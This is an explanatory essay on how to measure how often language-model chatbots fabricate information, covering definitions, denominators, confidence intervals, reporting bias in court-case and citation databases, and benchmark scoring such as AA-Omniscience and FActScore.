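# Measuring how often AI systems fabricate information, and whether the failures are widespread or confined to particular patterns

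## What it means to call failures systemic or pattern-specific

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text. Their writing is fluent whether or not it is correct, so false statements, such as a reference to a book that doesn't exist, can look true. Researchers call such errors hallucinations, and they measure how often they happen and on which requests.

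Most people encounter fabrication without measuring it. A user might ask a chatbot for references, look them up in a library catalogue, find that one does not exist, and conclude, "It makes everything up." That conclusion combines several claims, which are easier to separate once we know what the program was doing.

During training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers until it assigns high probability to similar text. Later training pushes it towards useful replies. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text; the software picks one, adds it to the answer and repeats the calculation. Unless the product has a search tool, no step involves checking a catalogue, so the same procedure produces both real and invented titles. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues,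 2025) reports that three popular models, when asked about Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different title and year. All three titles sound like computer science dissertations, but none is correct.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes it as a model confidently giving an answer that isn't true. A fabrication is a hallucination about something that does not exist, such as a source, a court case, or a software function.

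True according to what, though? Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, build their definition around that question. They ask the tester to name a reference world W, meaning whatever settles the truth for the task at hand: a document, a database, the official list of Nobel prizes. The tester also states which part of W the model can see, and a conflict policy P, which decides which source wins when two disagree. Then the tester splits the answer y into its separate factual claims, C(y), and marks each claim true, false or unknown. Given an input x, the answer hallucinates if and only if

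T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y),

where T is the marking that W and P determine. On this definition a single false claim among forty makes the whole answer a hallucination, so counting bad answers and counting bad claims will give very different rates. "Unknown" also matters. In one of their examples a model states that Freedonia, a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, has two million inhabitants. Nothing settles the matter, so Liu and colleagues mark the claim unknown. A definition that includes unsupported statements would count it. Anyone comparing two published rates should check which rule each used.

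Three other kinds of failure are similar to hallucination. One is the outdated answer, which was once true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a standard test set for hallucination, gives the example of a model whose training text ends in September 2023. Asked about the latest Summer Olympics, the model names Tokyo, although Paris has since held the 2024 Games. *HalluLens* does not count this as a hallucination because the answer agrees with everything in the training text, but OpenAI's one-line definition would. A practical reason to separate the two is that they need different remedies. Newer information would correct the Olympics answer, but it would not help a model that describes a Hong Kong bookstore that never existed. In that case, the model should say that it does not know.

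An omission leaves out something the reader needed, such as a warning that appears in a drug leaflet but not in its summary. Every sentence in the summary may still be true, so a count of hallucinations will not include the omission, even though it can do more harm than an invented date.

A reasoning slip starts from correct facts but reaches a wrong result, as when both revenue figures are right but the difference between them is wrong. The line between slips and hallucinations is blurry. Liu and colleagues separate a wrong picture of the world from a planning error, where the picture is right but the chosen action is poor. But Kalai and colleagues count it as hallucination when models say "DEEPSEEK" has 2, 3 or even 7 Ds (it has one). It is probably sensible to record slips separately and state whether the headline rate includes them.

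### Errors against the world and errors against a document

Suppose a user supplies a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Liu and colleagues point out that a researcher studying summaries would mark this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher studying general questions would mark it correct.

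An AI system's error can be a false claim about real people, events or publications, or a departure from a text that the user supplied. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) uses the common technical names for the two standards involved, factuality for agreement with the world and faithfulness for agreement with the source. An answer can fail on either one alone. If a supplied document says the 2024 Olympics were held in Cape Town and the user asks where the document says they were held, "Paris" is factually correct but unfaithful to the document.

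An error about a supplied document can do considerable damage. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* reports that a New Mexico lawyer gave ChatGPT a transcript and other case materials, expecting a reliable summary, and filed a brief containing testimony from witnesses who did not exist. The state's Supreme Court fined him $5,000 in September 2026. A reader can check such an output by going through the transcript carefully, but checking a claim about the world may require searching several databases, and a missing record may only mean that the database has a gap.

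Many papers use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" for roughly this division, but the terms are easy to confuse. Bang and colleagues call a conflict with the supplied text intrinsic and a conflict with the training data extrinsic. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, cites their taxonomy but reverses the two labels. "Against the world" and "against a document" are clumsier but harder to mix up.

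### Three claims inside one word

A hallucination rate can give a very different impression depending on its denominator, the total by which the number of hallucinations is divided. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked about 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from leading conferences on AI and computer security. They confirmed 739 as invalid, a class that includes badly garbled references to real papers as well as untraceable ones. These make up about 0.03% of the citations, but 1.07% of the papers contain at least one, a rate some thirty times higher.

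The prompt population is the full set of requests that a claim covers, such as every question a law firm's staff asked a chatbot in a year. Nobody can check them all, so a tester draws a sample. The user with the missing book is making a claim about all requests from a sample of one reply.

Testers then divide the population into categories by subject, such as medicine, by task, such as summarising a document, or by both. Spread is how much the true hallucination rate differs between categories.

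The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, studied whether faults in AI answers about the news were isolated or systemic. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed four AI assistants. In the EBU's press release (2025), its media director called the failings "systemic, cross-border, and multilingual". According to the news report *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems, and 20% had major accuracy errors.

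That is good evidence that faults are frequent and occur across countries, languages and products. However, every question concerned news, so the study does not show how the same assistants perform on other subjects, such as chemistry or contract law. The 45% also includes weak sourcing and outdated facts as well as invented details, so hallucinations account for only part of it. Finding the same fault in many countries also does not by itself show that it has the same cause in each.

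"Systemic" can mean that failures are frequent, that they occur across many categories, or that they have a shared cause, and any one of these can be true without the other two.

In another part of their work, Xu and colleagues found *frequent* failures when they asked 13 models for lists of computer science references. Half of the 331,809 citations they extracted were invalid, and the rate for individual models ranged from 14% to 95%. These results come from one task, and models can do far better on others. *HalluWorld* (2026), from Liu's group, tests models in artificial settings such as chess, where the truth is known exactly. The leading models were close to perfect on information directly in front of them, but still unreliable on memory and on working out what happens next. Xu and colleagues did not find a single cause for the invalid references. Online search, step-by-step prompting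 and the number of references requested had no consistent effect across models.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. It compared the share of references that match no known publication before and after chatbots came into use, and treated the excess as hallucinated. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% in a collection of biology preprints and 1.91% in one of social science papers, with two other collections in between. These rates are low, but the problem was widespread. It appeared across fields, and in the physics, mathematics and computing collection it was scattered over many papers rather than concentrated in a few. The share of papers there with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more unmatched rose by 0.1 points. The study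 links the rise to the use of language models, but this does not explain why a model invents one reference and gets the next one right. The references had also already passed whatever checks the papers' authors made, so a low rate in published papers is not evidence of a low rate in chatbot answers.

Many failures can share one cause. Among their 739 invalid citations, Xu and colleagues found the same faulty entry, for a paper on a method called AugMix, in 16 papers at three AI conferences. Copying is the obvious explanation, particularly as 41.5% of the authors they surveyed admitted pasting in reference entries without checking them. That one cause would account for the error in 16 of 56,381 papers, none of them from the security conferences. People did the copying here, but a model can fail in the same narrow way if one faulty entry recurs in its training text.

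For measurement, it is best to call failures systemic if they occur at a stated, material rate in most categories of the prompt population, because that definition can be tested. Whether the failures share a cause is a separate question.

### Pattern-specific failures and how finely to cut

Failures are pattern-specific if they concentrate in prompts that share an identifiable feature, such as a request for citations. Whether failures count as pattern-specific or systemic depends on how the tester divides prompts into categories, so the two terms are not quite opposites.

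For his audit, Naser asked ten models questions in four academic fields, both with and without a request for references. He then searched three scholarly databases for each reference the models produced.

| Field | References requested: share that failed the check | References not requested: citations produced |
|---|---|---|
| Language processing and AI | 26.6% | 0 |
| Biomedical research | 39.4% | 0 |
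| Climate and environmental science | 41.8% | 0 |
| Structural engineering | 50.1% | 0 |

The table's rows show that fabricated references are highly pattern-specific. They appear only where a user asks for references, and Naser's software found no citations in 3,030 answers without such a request. The middle column shows that they appear in every field. The same prompts therefore produce one bad category when sorted by task and four out of four when sorted by subject. These results are consistent, provided each report states how the prompts were sorted.

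Which fields have a "material" rate also depends on the threshold. All four exceed 25%, but only structural engineering exceeds 45%. The percentages also overstate how many references were invented, because Naser counted a reference as hallucinated whenever it fell short of a strict matching score. Of the references he flagged, 58% were near-matches, probably real papers with some detail wrong. A second model with web search examined 75 near-matches and judged 71 to be genuine. Counting the near-matches as real lowers the overall rate from about 42% to about 17%.

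Dividing prompts into narrower categories can also reveal differences within what looked like a single category. In the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, the best of the 13 models, from DeepSeek, had an overall rate of 14%. Across the 40 branches of computer science they tested, its rate ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in the branch for work that fits nowhere else. But if the categories are so narrow that each holds only a handful of prompts, some will have very high rates by chance alone.

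### The evidence each claim needs

To show that failures are frequent, a tester needs to specify the population of prompts, state the denominator and choose the sample without regard to whether the answers look suspicious. Xu and colleagues present their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of everyday use, because their prompts demanded fixed blocks of references, which is not how people usually write papers.

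To show that failures are widespread, a tester needs to measure the failure rate separately for each category, using enough prompts to estimate each rate reliably. The tester should choose the categories, and decide what failure rate counts as material, before counting failures. An overall average is not enough, because two systems with the same average can have failures distributed quite differently across categories.

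A shared cause is the hardest of the three to establish, because even high and uniform failure rates cannot prove one. That requires a comparison that changes only the suspected cause. Naser's comparison of questions with and without a request for references comes close, and it does identify a trigger. But his further suggestion that hallucination is "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic" is too strong, because an answer with no citations cannot contain a fabricated one, and he did not check the other statements in those answers. Bang and colleagues list several possible sources of hallucination, including gaps in the training text, contradictions within it and faults in the model itself. Kalai and colleagues argue for a common pressure: training and testing reward guessing over admitting ignorance. These accounts are compatible, because the pressure to guess could be the same everywhere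 while gaps in the training text determine where the guesses go wrong. Failures with a shared cause would then still be unevenly spread.

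## What one user's bad experience can show

The user who looked up a chatbot's references and found that one book did not exist has proved that the chatbot can invent a book, but not how often it does so. One bad answer out of one is a rate of 100%, which few people would take seriously, but it is less obvious how far below 100% the true rate could be.

### What a handful of answers can rule out

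A confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well. For very small samples, the safest kind is the exact binomial interval, which statistical software often lists as "Clopper–Pearson". Suppose a user checks n answers and x of them contain hallucinations. The lower end of the 95% interval is the rate at which x or more of the n answers would contain hallucinations only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which x or fewer would contain them only 2.5% of the time.

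With one failure in one trial, the chance of that result equals the failure rate, so the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 2.5%. The upper end is 100%, because a model that always fails would produce the same result.

| Answers checked | Answers with a hallucination | Exact 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 10 | 3 | 6.7% to 65.2% |
| 30 | 0 | 0% to 11.6% |
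| 400 | 1 | 0.006% to 1.4% |

Ten answers are only slightly better evidence of a model's failure rate than one. A user who sees three failures in ten answers could be using a model that fails once in fifteen answers or one that fails in nearly two out of three.

The bottom row is there because few people complain about the first answer they ever received. Suppose the user with the missing book had checked 400 answers over a year and found only this one bad. The true rate is then probably below 1.4%. If we left out the 399 good answers and counted only the failure, the rate would seem to be above 2.5%.

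The opposite claim, "it never fails for me", needs the same analysis. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Thirty clean answers therefore can't rule out rates up to about 10%. (The table has 11.6% because a two-sided interval reserves only 2.5% for the upper end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% there.) Supporting a claim of "under 1%" takes about 300 clean answers, and "under 0.1%" takes about 3,000. Only checked answers count, so n is zero for a user who has never looked up a reference.

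Two people who disagree about how often a chatbot fabricates information may both be reporting accurately. If it does so in 5% of its answers, one user in twenty will see a fabrication in the first answer, and about one in five will see none in thirty answers.

### Failures that people choose to report

All these intervals are valid only if nobody picked the answers because they were wrong. Screenshots on social media don't meet that condition, since people post the book the AI invented and leave out the forty real ones it named.

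If chatbots gave a billion answers a day and 0.1% contained a hallucination, they would give a million false answers a day. If users posted only one in 10,000 of those, a hundred new examples would appear daily. At a hallucination rate of 10%, there would be 100 million false answers and 10,000 posts a day. At either rate, somebody would almost certainly post a failure on any given day.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Somebody would almost certainly post a failure at either the high rate or the low one, so the ratio for such a post is close to 1, and the post gives almost no reason to prefer the high rate. A false answer drawn at random is much stronger evidence for the high rate, even if it is word for word the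 same as the posted one. The chance of drawing a false answer is 10% at the high rate and 0.1% at the low one, a ratio of 100.

To estimate the hallucination rate from the number of bad answers users post, an outsider would need to know how many answers the chatbots gave and what share of the bad ones users post. A rise from 100 posts to 10,000 could mean that chatbots hallucinate a hundred times as often, or that users are a hundred times as likely to post the bad answers they get.

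### A count of court cases without a denominator

The best-documented collection of reported failures comes from the courts. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan, P. Kevin Castel, sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such decisions. It includes those in which the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and some in which AI use was alleged but not established. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 2,184 cases in the database as of 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, wrote in November that more than 800 of the cases worldwide involve licensed lawyers.

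These figures don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people prepared with AI. Charlotin's count can also miss fabricated cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many fabrications probably go unspotted, and that judges leave many of the spotted ones out of their decisions. Most US decisions also come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. The count also depends on who compiles it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared three counts of US cases from early June: Charlotin had 1,058, while the legal research platforms Lexis and Westlaw had 889 and 797.

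The missing denominator is just as much of a problem for anyone who wants to play the matter down. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) considers the argument that the 719 cases then in the database were a tiny share of US litigation. They may have been, but much of that litigation presumably involved no chatbot, so the share could be tiny even if AI-assisted filings often contained fabrications.

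Growth in the count is also hard to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, so the total tripled in under ten months. Fortune (2026) put the pace in May at around five a day, up from two or three a month before Charlotin started. The increase is more likely to come from more people using the models than from the models getting worse. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges may also have started checking more carefully. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that hallucinated citations in court filings grew steadily. Unlike the filings, tests measure the models themselves, and the paper reports that the share of false citations in tests of successive GPT models did not consistently fall.

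Comparisons within the database have the same problem. Vaquill counted 885 US entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers, but nobody can tell which group is more careless without knowing how many AI-assisted filings each made. ChatGPT appears most often in the lawyers' entries, but it may also be the tool lawyers use most, and about four fifths of those entries do not identify a tool. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026) provisionally classes 64% of the 100 entries in his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* as involving people without a lawyer, but he warns that such figures describe his collection and do not establish comparative rates of error.

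Checking every item in a defined set avoids the problem because the total is known. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an audit of 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences, which found 295 with hallucinated references. The share of papers affected rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. These rates cover only finished papers.

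Charlotin's database shows that trained lawyers file fabrications in real courts, and that this was still happening three years after Castel's ruling. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported examples from 35 countries. The count of confirmed entries is a minimum for how often this has happened. The entries also record what went wrong, such as a case that does not exist, a false quotation from a real case, or a real case that does not support the point. A tester can turn each type of error into a set of prompts.

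### Asking again

A user who doubts that one failure is enough might put the same question to the chatbot nine more times. If all ten answers are wrong, the exact interval starts at 69%, which sounds damning. It applies only to that question, however. Each prompt has its own probability of producing a hallucination, p₁ for the first prompt, p₂ for the second and so on. The rate for a population of N prompts is the average,

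(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N.

Repeating the first prompt gives a better and better estimate of p₁ and no direct information about the other terms.

The repeats may not be independent trials. Many models have a temperature setting, which controls how randomly they choose each fragment of text. At zero, the model picks the most probable fragment every time, so ten runs will give much the same answer. The same inventions can also recur in an ordinary chat. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* describes a case in which ChatGPT, when prompted again, returned the same invented titles with different years and catalogue numbers.

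Asking more questions in the same conversation is even less informative. The model receives the earlier messages as part of its input, so if it invents a book in its first answer, it can build on that invention in the second. A user who then asks for a summary of the book and a list of its chapters can get three false answers from one mistake. Statisticians call this dependence "clustering", and it makes a sample less informative than its size suggests.

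Asking the model to fix its mistakes does not produce an independent test either. The Straits Times describes a Louisiana lawyer who used Claude to write a brief. A clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft, so the lawyer told Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that were either missing from the original rulings or misrepresented. The two faulty drafts count as one case because they were versions of the same brief.

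Asking the same questions repeatedly is the right way to find out whether a chatbot's answers are stable. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, did this for a benchmark in 2026. According to the charity's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its team asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support. The team annotated the answers by hand and scored them for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility (which includes balance on political questions).

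The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation about the more sensitive civic topics. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model failed to give a coherent answer.

When answers vary like this, two users who ask the same question on different days can form opposite opinions of the same product. A correct answer on Monday is also poor evidence that the company has fixed Sunday's error. Asking 22 questions a day for ten weeks yields 1,540 answers per chatbot, enough to study how the answers vary. But the benchmark does not provide a general hallucination rate, because it uses only 22 questions and several of its criteria cover faults other than hallucination.

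### One man's biography

A test based on one person can still be careful. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) gave each model the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checked the answers himself. Monperrus, a software researcher in Sweden, could catch small errors about details such as his birth date or doctoral supervisor that an outside checker might miss. He used the same wording throughout and set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it. His abstract lists 29 models, but his full ranking lists 33, which he queried between April 2025 and February 2026. Thirteen of the 33 made no false claims. Others gave him the wrong birth year, the wrong university or awards he never won, and one made at least ten errors.

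His choice of prompt did not depend on a model having failed, which makes this better evidence than a complaint. But the ranking is based on only one answer per model. If a model's one answer had no errors, the exact 95% confidence interval for its rate of answers with errors is 0% to 97.5%. Chance could explain some odd results in the ranking. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 made no errors while GPT-5.1 made two, and Gemini 2.0 Flash made none while the later Gemini 3 Pro made four. Answer length also matters. The longest answer was eight times as long as the shortest and had the most errors, while the shortest had none.

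Monperrus argues that his benchmark is representative of questions about "average individuals" because he is not widely known. But he is probably not average in this respect, since he has a public doctoral thesis, publications and open-source software, and most people have left far less text for a model to learn from. He also has no known namesakes, which makes answers easier to check but removes a common source of mix-ups. The benchmark is better described as a sample of one from biographies of moderately visible researchers with distinctive names. His plan to add other researchers would improve it more than adding more models would.

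### From a complaint to a test

A complaint is still useful as a source of hypotheses. Turning one into a test takes six steps.

1. Write down the suspected pattern before running anything else. "It makes things up" is too vague. "It invents books when someone asks for reading on the history of a small town" names a feature that a prompt either has or lacks.
2. Save the exact prompt, the rest of the conversation, the date, the model version and the settings, including whether web search was on. A company can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name.
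3. Write about 50 fresh prompts that have the feature, each about a different town, and a matched control for each. The control should differ only in the suspected feature, so here it could ask for books on the history of a large city in the same region. It must also leave room for the same failure, which Naser's citation-free answers did not. Leave out the original prompt, because its failure is the reason for the test.
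4. Fix the grading rule before seeing any answers. For instance, an answer fails if at least one of its books is missing from two named library catalogues. Decide in advance how to treat a real book with the wrong year, and an answer in which the model says it does not know.
5. Run every prompt once, each in a new conversation, with the same version and settings.
6. Grade the answers, preferably without knowing which group each came from, and compare the groups.

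Suppose 20 of the 50 small-town prompts fail and 5 of the 50 controls do. The exact intervals are 26% to 55% and 3% to 22%, which do not overlap. Because the prompts come in pairs, comparing the results within each pair gives a sharper test. Suppose both prompts fail in three pairs, only the small-town prompt fails in 17, and only the control fails in two. If the size of the place made no difference, either prompt would be equally likely to be the one that failed in each of the 19 uneven pairs, and a split at least as lopsided as 17 to 2 would occur less than once in a thousand tests. This result would be good evidence for the user's suspicion, at least for prompts like those in the test.

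If 20 of the 50 small-town prompts failed and 18 of the 50 other prompts did too, the complaint would have been too narrow, because the model often invents books and small towns have little to do with it. A result of 8 against 5 would be inconclusive, because samples of 50 can reliably detect only large differences. If none of the small-town prompts failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%, by the rule of three. It would then make sense to run the original prompt ten more times in new conversations. If it keeps failing, the description of the pattern leaves out something important about that prompt.

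## Counting fabrications and checking the answers

The small-town test counted an answer with one invented book the same as an answer with five, and it made no allowance for grading errors. Whether a test counts answers or individual fabrications can change the hallucination rate considerably, and so can grading errors.

### Claims and responses

Suppose 2% of a model's claims are false and each response contains 20 claims. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 claims are true is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about 33% of responses contain at least one error.

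The 33% falls if the errors cluster in the same responses. A hundred such responses contain 2,000 claims, of which 40 are false. If those 40 were scattered at random, they would affect about 33 responses. If they came in groups of four, because one invented book leads to an invented author, publisher and date, they would affect only 10. Xu and colleagues' citation audit shows mild clustering. If each of the 739 invalid citations it found had been in a different paper, 1.31% of the papers would have contained one, but the actual share was 1.07%.

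Length also changes the rate per response. If 2% of claims are false and errors are independent, about 10% of five-claim responses contain an error, compared with 64% of fifty-claim responses. A developer could therefore improve the rate per response by making answers shorter, even if no claim became more reliable. The rate per claim, by contrast, can be improved by adding easy claims. If one of a biography's ten claims is false, adding ten claims that nobody could get wrong lowers the rate from 10% to 5%.

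There are also two ways to average over claims. If one response has 50 claims, one of them false, and another has five claims, two of them false, pooling the claims gives 3 out of 55, or 5.5%. Averaging the two responses' rates, 2% and 40%, gives 21%. Pooling gives long responses more weight, while averaging the rates treats every response equally. Published reports should state which method they used.

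The right unit depends on how people use the answers. A lawyer who pastes a whole answer into a brief needs the rate per response, because a single invented case can lead to a fine. An editor who will check every claim anyway can use the rate per claim to estimate how many corrections to expect. Some tests use the stricter per-response unit in their scoring. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a set of 120 legal tasks from Harvey, a maker of legal software. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives a task a score of zero if the finished document contains any material hallucination.

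### Questions the model could have declined

A model can also abstain, and then the tester has to decide whether the abstentions belong in the denominator. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test around this choice. They put 6,000 difficult short-answer questions to each model without giving it search tools, and told it that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. They then sorted the answers into four groups: c correct, p partly correct, i incorrect and a abstained. Their hallucination rate is

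i / (p + i + a),

and their overall score, the Omniscience Index, is

100 (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The denominator excludes correct answers, so a rate of 86% does not mean that 86% of all answers are wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (April 2026) reported exactly that rate for GPT-5.5 and 57% accuracy, the highest the company had recorded. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 36%. Many readers would conclude that GPT-5.5 invents things more than twice as often as Claude.

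We can test that conclusion by scaling the results to 100 questions. GPT-5.5 answers 57 correctly and fails on 43. It gives wrong answers to 86% of those 43, or about 37, and abstains on the other 6 (ignoring partly correct answers). It therefore attempts 94 questions and gets 39% of them wrong. The index should be 57 − 37 = 20, which matches the score in the April edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page.

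The same page gives Claude Opus 4.7 an index of 26, which is enough to work out its accuracy. Per 100 questions, c − i = 26 and i = 0.36 × (100 − c). Substituting the second equation into the first gives 1.36c = 62, so c is about 46 and i about 20. Opus abstained on roughly 35 questions and got 30% of the other 65 wrong. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also in the table, had a rate of 50% and an index of 33.

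| Model | Correct | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 39% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 29% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 30% | 36% |

GPT-5.5's rate is 2.4 times that of Opus among questions not answered correctly, 1.9 times among all questions and 1.3 times among attempted ones. Gemini looks clearly worse than Opus in the last column but slightly better in the column for attempted questions. That narrow lead could disappear if the two models gave different numbers of partly correct answers, which the calculation ignores. The other columns don't have this problem, because the number of wrong answers follows directly from the accuracy and the hallucination rate, however many answers were partly correct.

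Each denominator suits a different purpose. The share of attempted questions helps a user judge how far to trust an answer, but models attempt different questions, so comparing them on the same set requires the share of all questions. The share of questions not answered correctly shows how a model behaves when it lacks the knowledge to answer, which matters to a developer who wants it to search the web in those cases. All three figures depend on the instruction to admit ignorance, which few ordinary users include in their prompts.

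### What a wrong answer costs

The index adds one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention. If a model has a probability q of being right, answering earns q − (1 − q) points on average, which is above zero only when q exceeds 50%. With a penalty of k points instead of one, the break-even probability is k / (1 + k). For a lawyer who thinks an invented case does ten times as much harm as a real one does good, k is 10, so the model should answer only when it is at least 91% likely to be right.

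The size of the penalty can change which model comes first. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might subtract only half a point. On the April figures, that would give GPT-5.5 about 38 and Opus about 36, reversing their order. The two models would tie at a penalty of roughly two thirds of a point. The right penalty depends on how much a mistake harms the user, which the data don't measure.

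### The lowest rate in September 2026

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and an index of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that it would have ranked fourth on the index among the 36 models they tested. They considered the problem rare in practice because every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

A model later came close to doing this. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a small model from the Chinese group OpenBMB. It has one billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and so has little room to store facts. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reports that the model declined the vast majority of questions. Its index was −1. Allowing for rounding, this combination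 of index and rate is possible only if the model answered no more than about 1% of the questions correctly.

That is still better than guessing. Similarly small models that usually guessed got scores between −70 and −89 from Artificial Analysis. But the 1% rate doesn't show how reliable the model's answers are, because the model gave so few.

MiniCPM5-2B, a larger model from the same family, attempted enough questions to show the difference. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it attempted 29% of them, answered 8% of all questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 22%. That rate covers only the 92% of questions it did not answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 20% of all questions. Around 70% of its attempted answers were therefore wrong, although its published hallucination rate was far lower than that of GPT-5.5.

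A low hallucination rate can also come from a model that knows a lot. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised test introduced in October 2026, lists a rate of 11% and an index of 54 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Those figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and was wrong on only about 5%. The rate alone can't distinguish such a model from one that rarely answers. A tester should publish all four counts, c, p, i and a, for each category, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

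### Expert review

All of these counts depend on correctly judging which answers are false. In the most thorough method, an expert marks each checkable claim in a response, looks it up in sources the tester named in advance, and records a verdict with the evidence for it. A second expert does the same for at least some of the responses without seeing the first expert's verdicts, and the two then discuss any disagreements.

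Raw agreement between graders can make their grading look more reliable than it is. Suppose two graders each mark 5% of claims as false, entirely at random. They will agree on about 90.5% of claims because both pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by one minus the agreement expected by chance. If two graders who each mark 5% of claims as false agree on 95% of claims, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When hallucinations are rare, a tester should report how often the graders agreed on the claims that at least one of them marked false.

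### Matching a reference answer

Expert review is slow, so many benchmarks ask questions with one short correct answer. The tester writes this reference answer in advance, and the grader only has to compare the model's answer with it.

Borderline cases still require judgement, and the rules for grading them affect the rate. One of Jackson and colleagues' questions asks which version of a software library introduced a certain feature. The reference answer is "1.5.0", and the rules mark "1.5" as incorrect. Another asks who first proposed a well-known thought experiment in philosophy. A model that says it does not know but names two possible people, one of them correct, counts as abstaining.

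Some of the rules conflict. They require a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer, but in one example "1.75" counts as correct for a man who is 1.73 metres tall. In another, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the reference is 28 million. A grader could apply these rules carefully and still treat similar answers differently. Anyone writing such rules should try them on a few dozen real answers first.

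The reference answer may also be wrong. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would appear to hallucinate on 3% of them. As models improve, mistakes in the test make up a larger share of the measured errors. For the October 2026 revision, Artificial Analysis corrected questions that were ambiguous or contained errors.

### Splitting a long answer into claims

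A biography or a legal memo has no single reference answer, so *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) breaks biographies into short statements that each contain one fact and checks every statement against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported only 58% of the statements from the ChatGPT of the time. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces Wikipedia with web searches. Its method, SAFE, has a language model carry out four steps.

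Suppose a chatbot writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911, a year after joining the French Academy of Sciences."

1. The grader splits the text into separate claims. Here there are three: the birthplace, the prize and the membership.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911" becomes "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911".
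3. It sets aside any claim that has no bearing on the user's question.
4. For each remaining claim, it runs several web searches, reads the results and decides whether they support the claim.

The first two claims pass and the third fails, because the Academy never admitted Curie. The response has one unsupported claim out of three.

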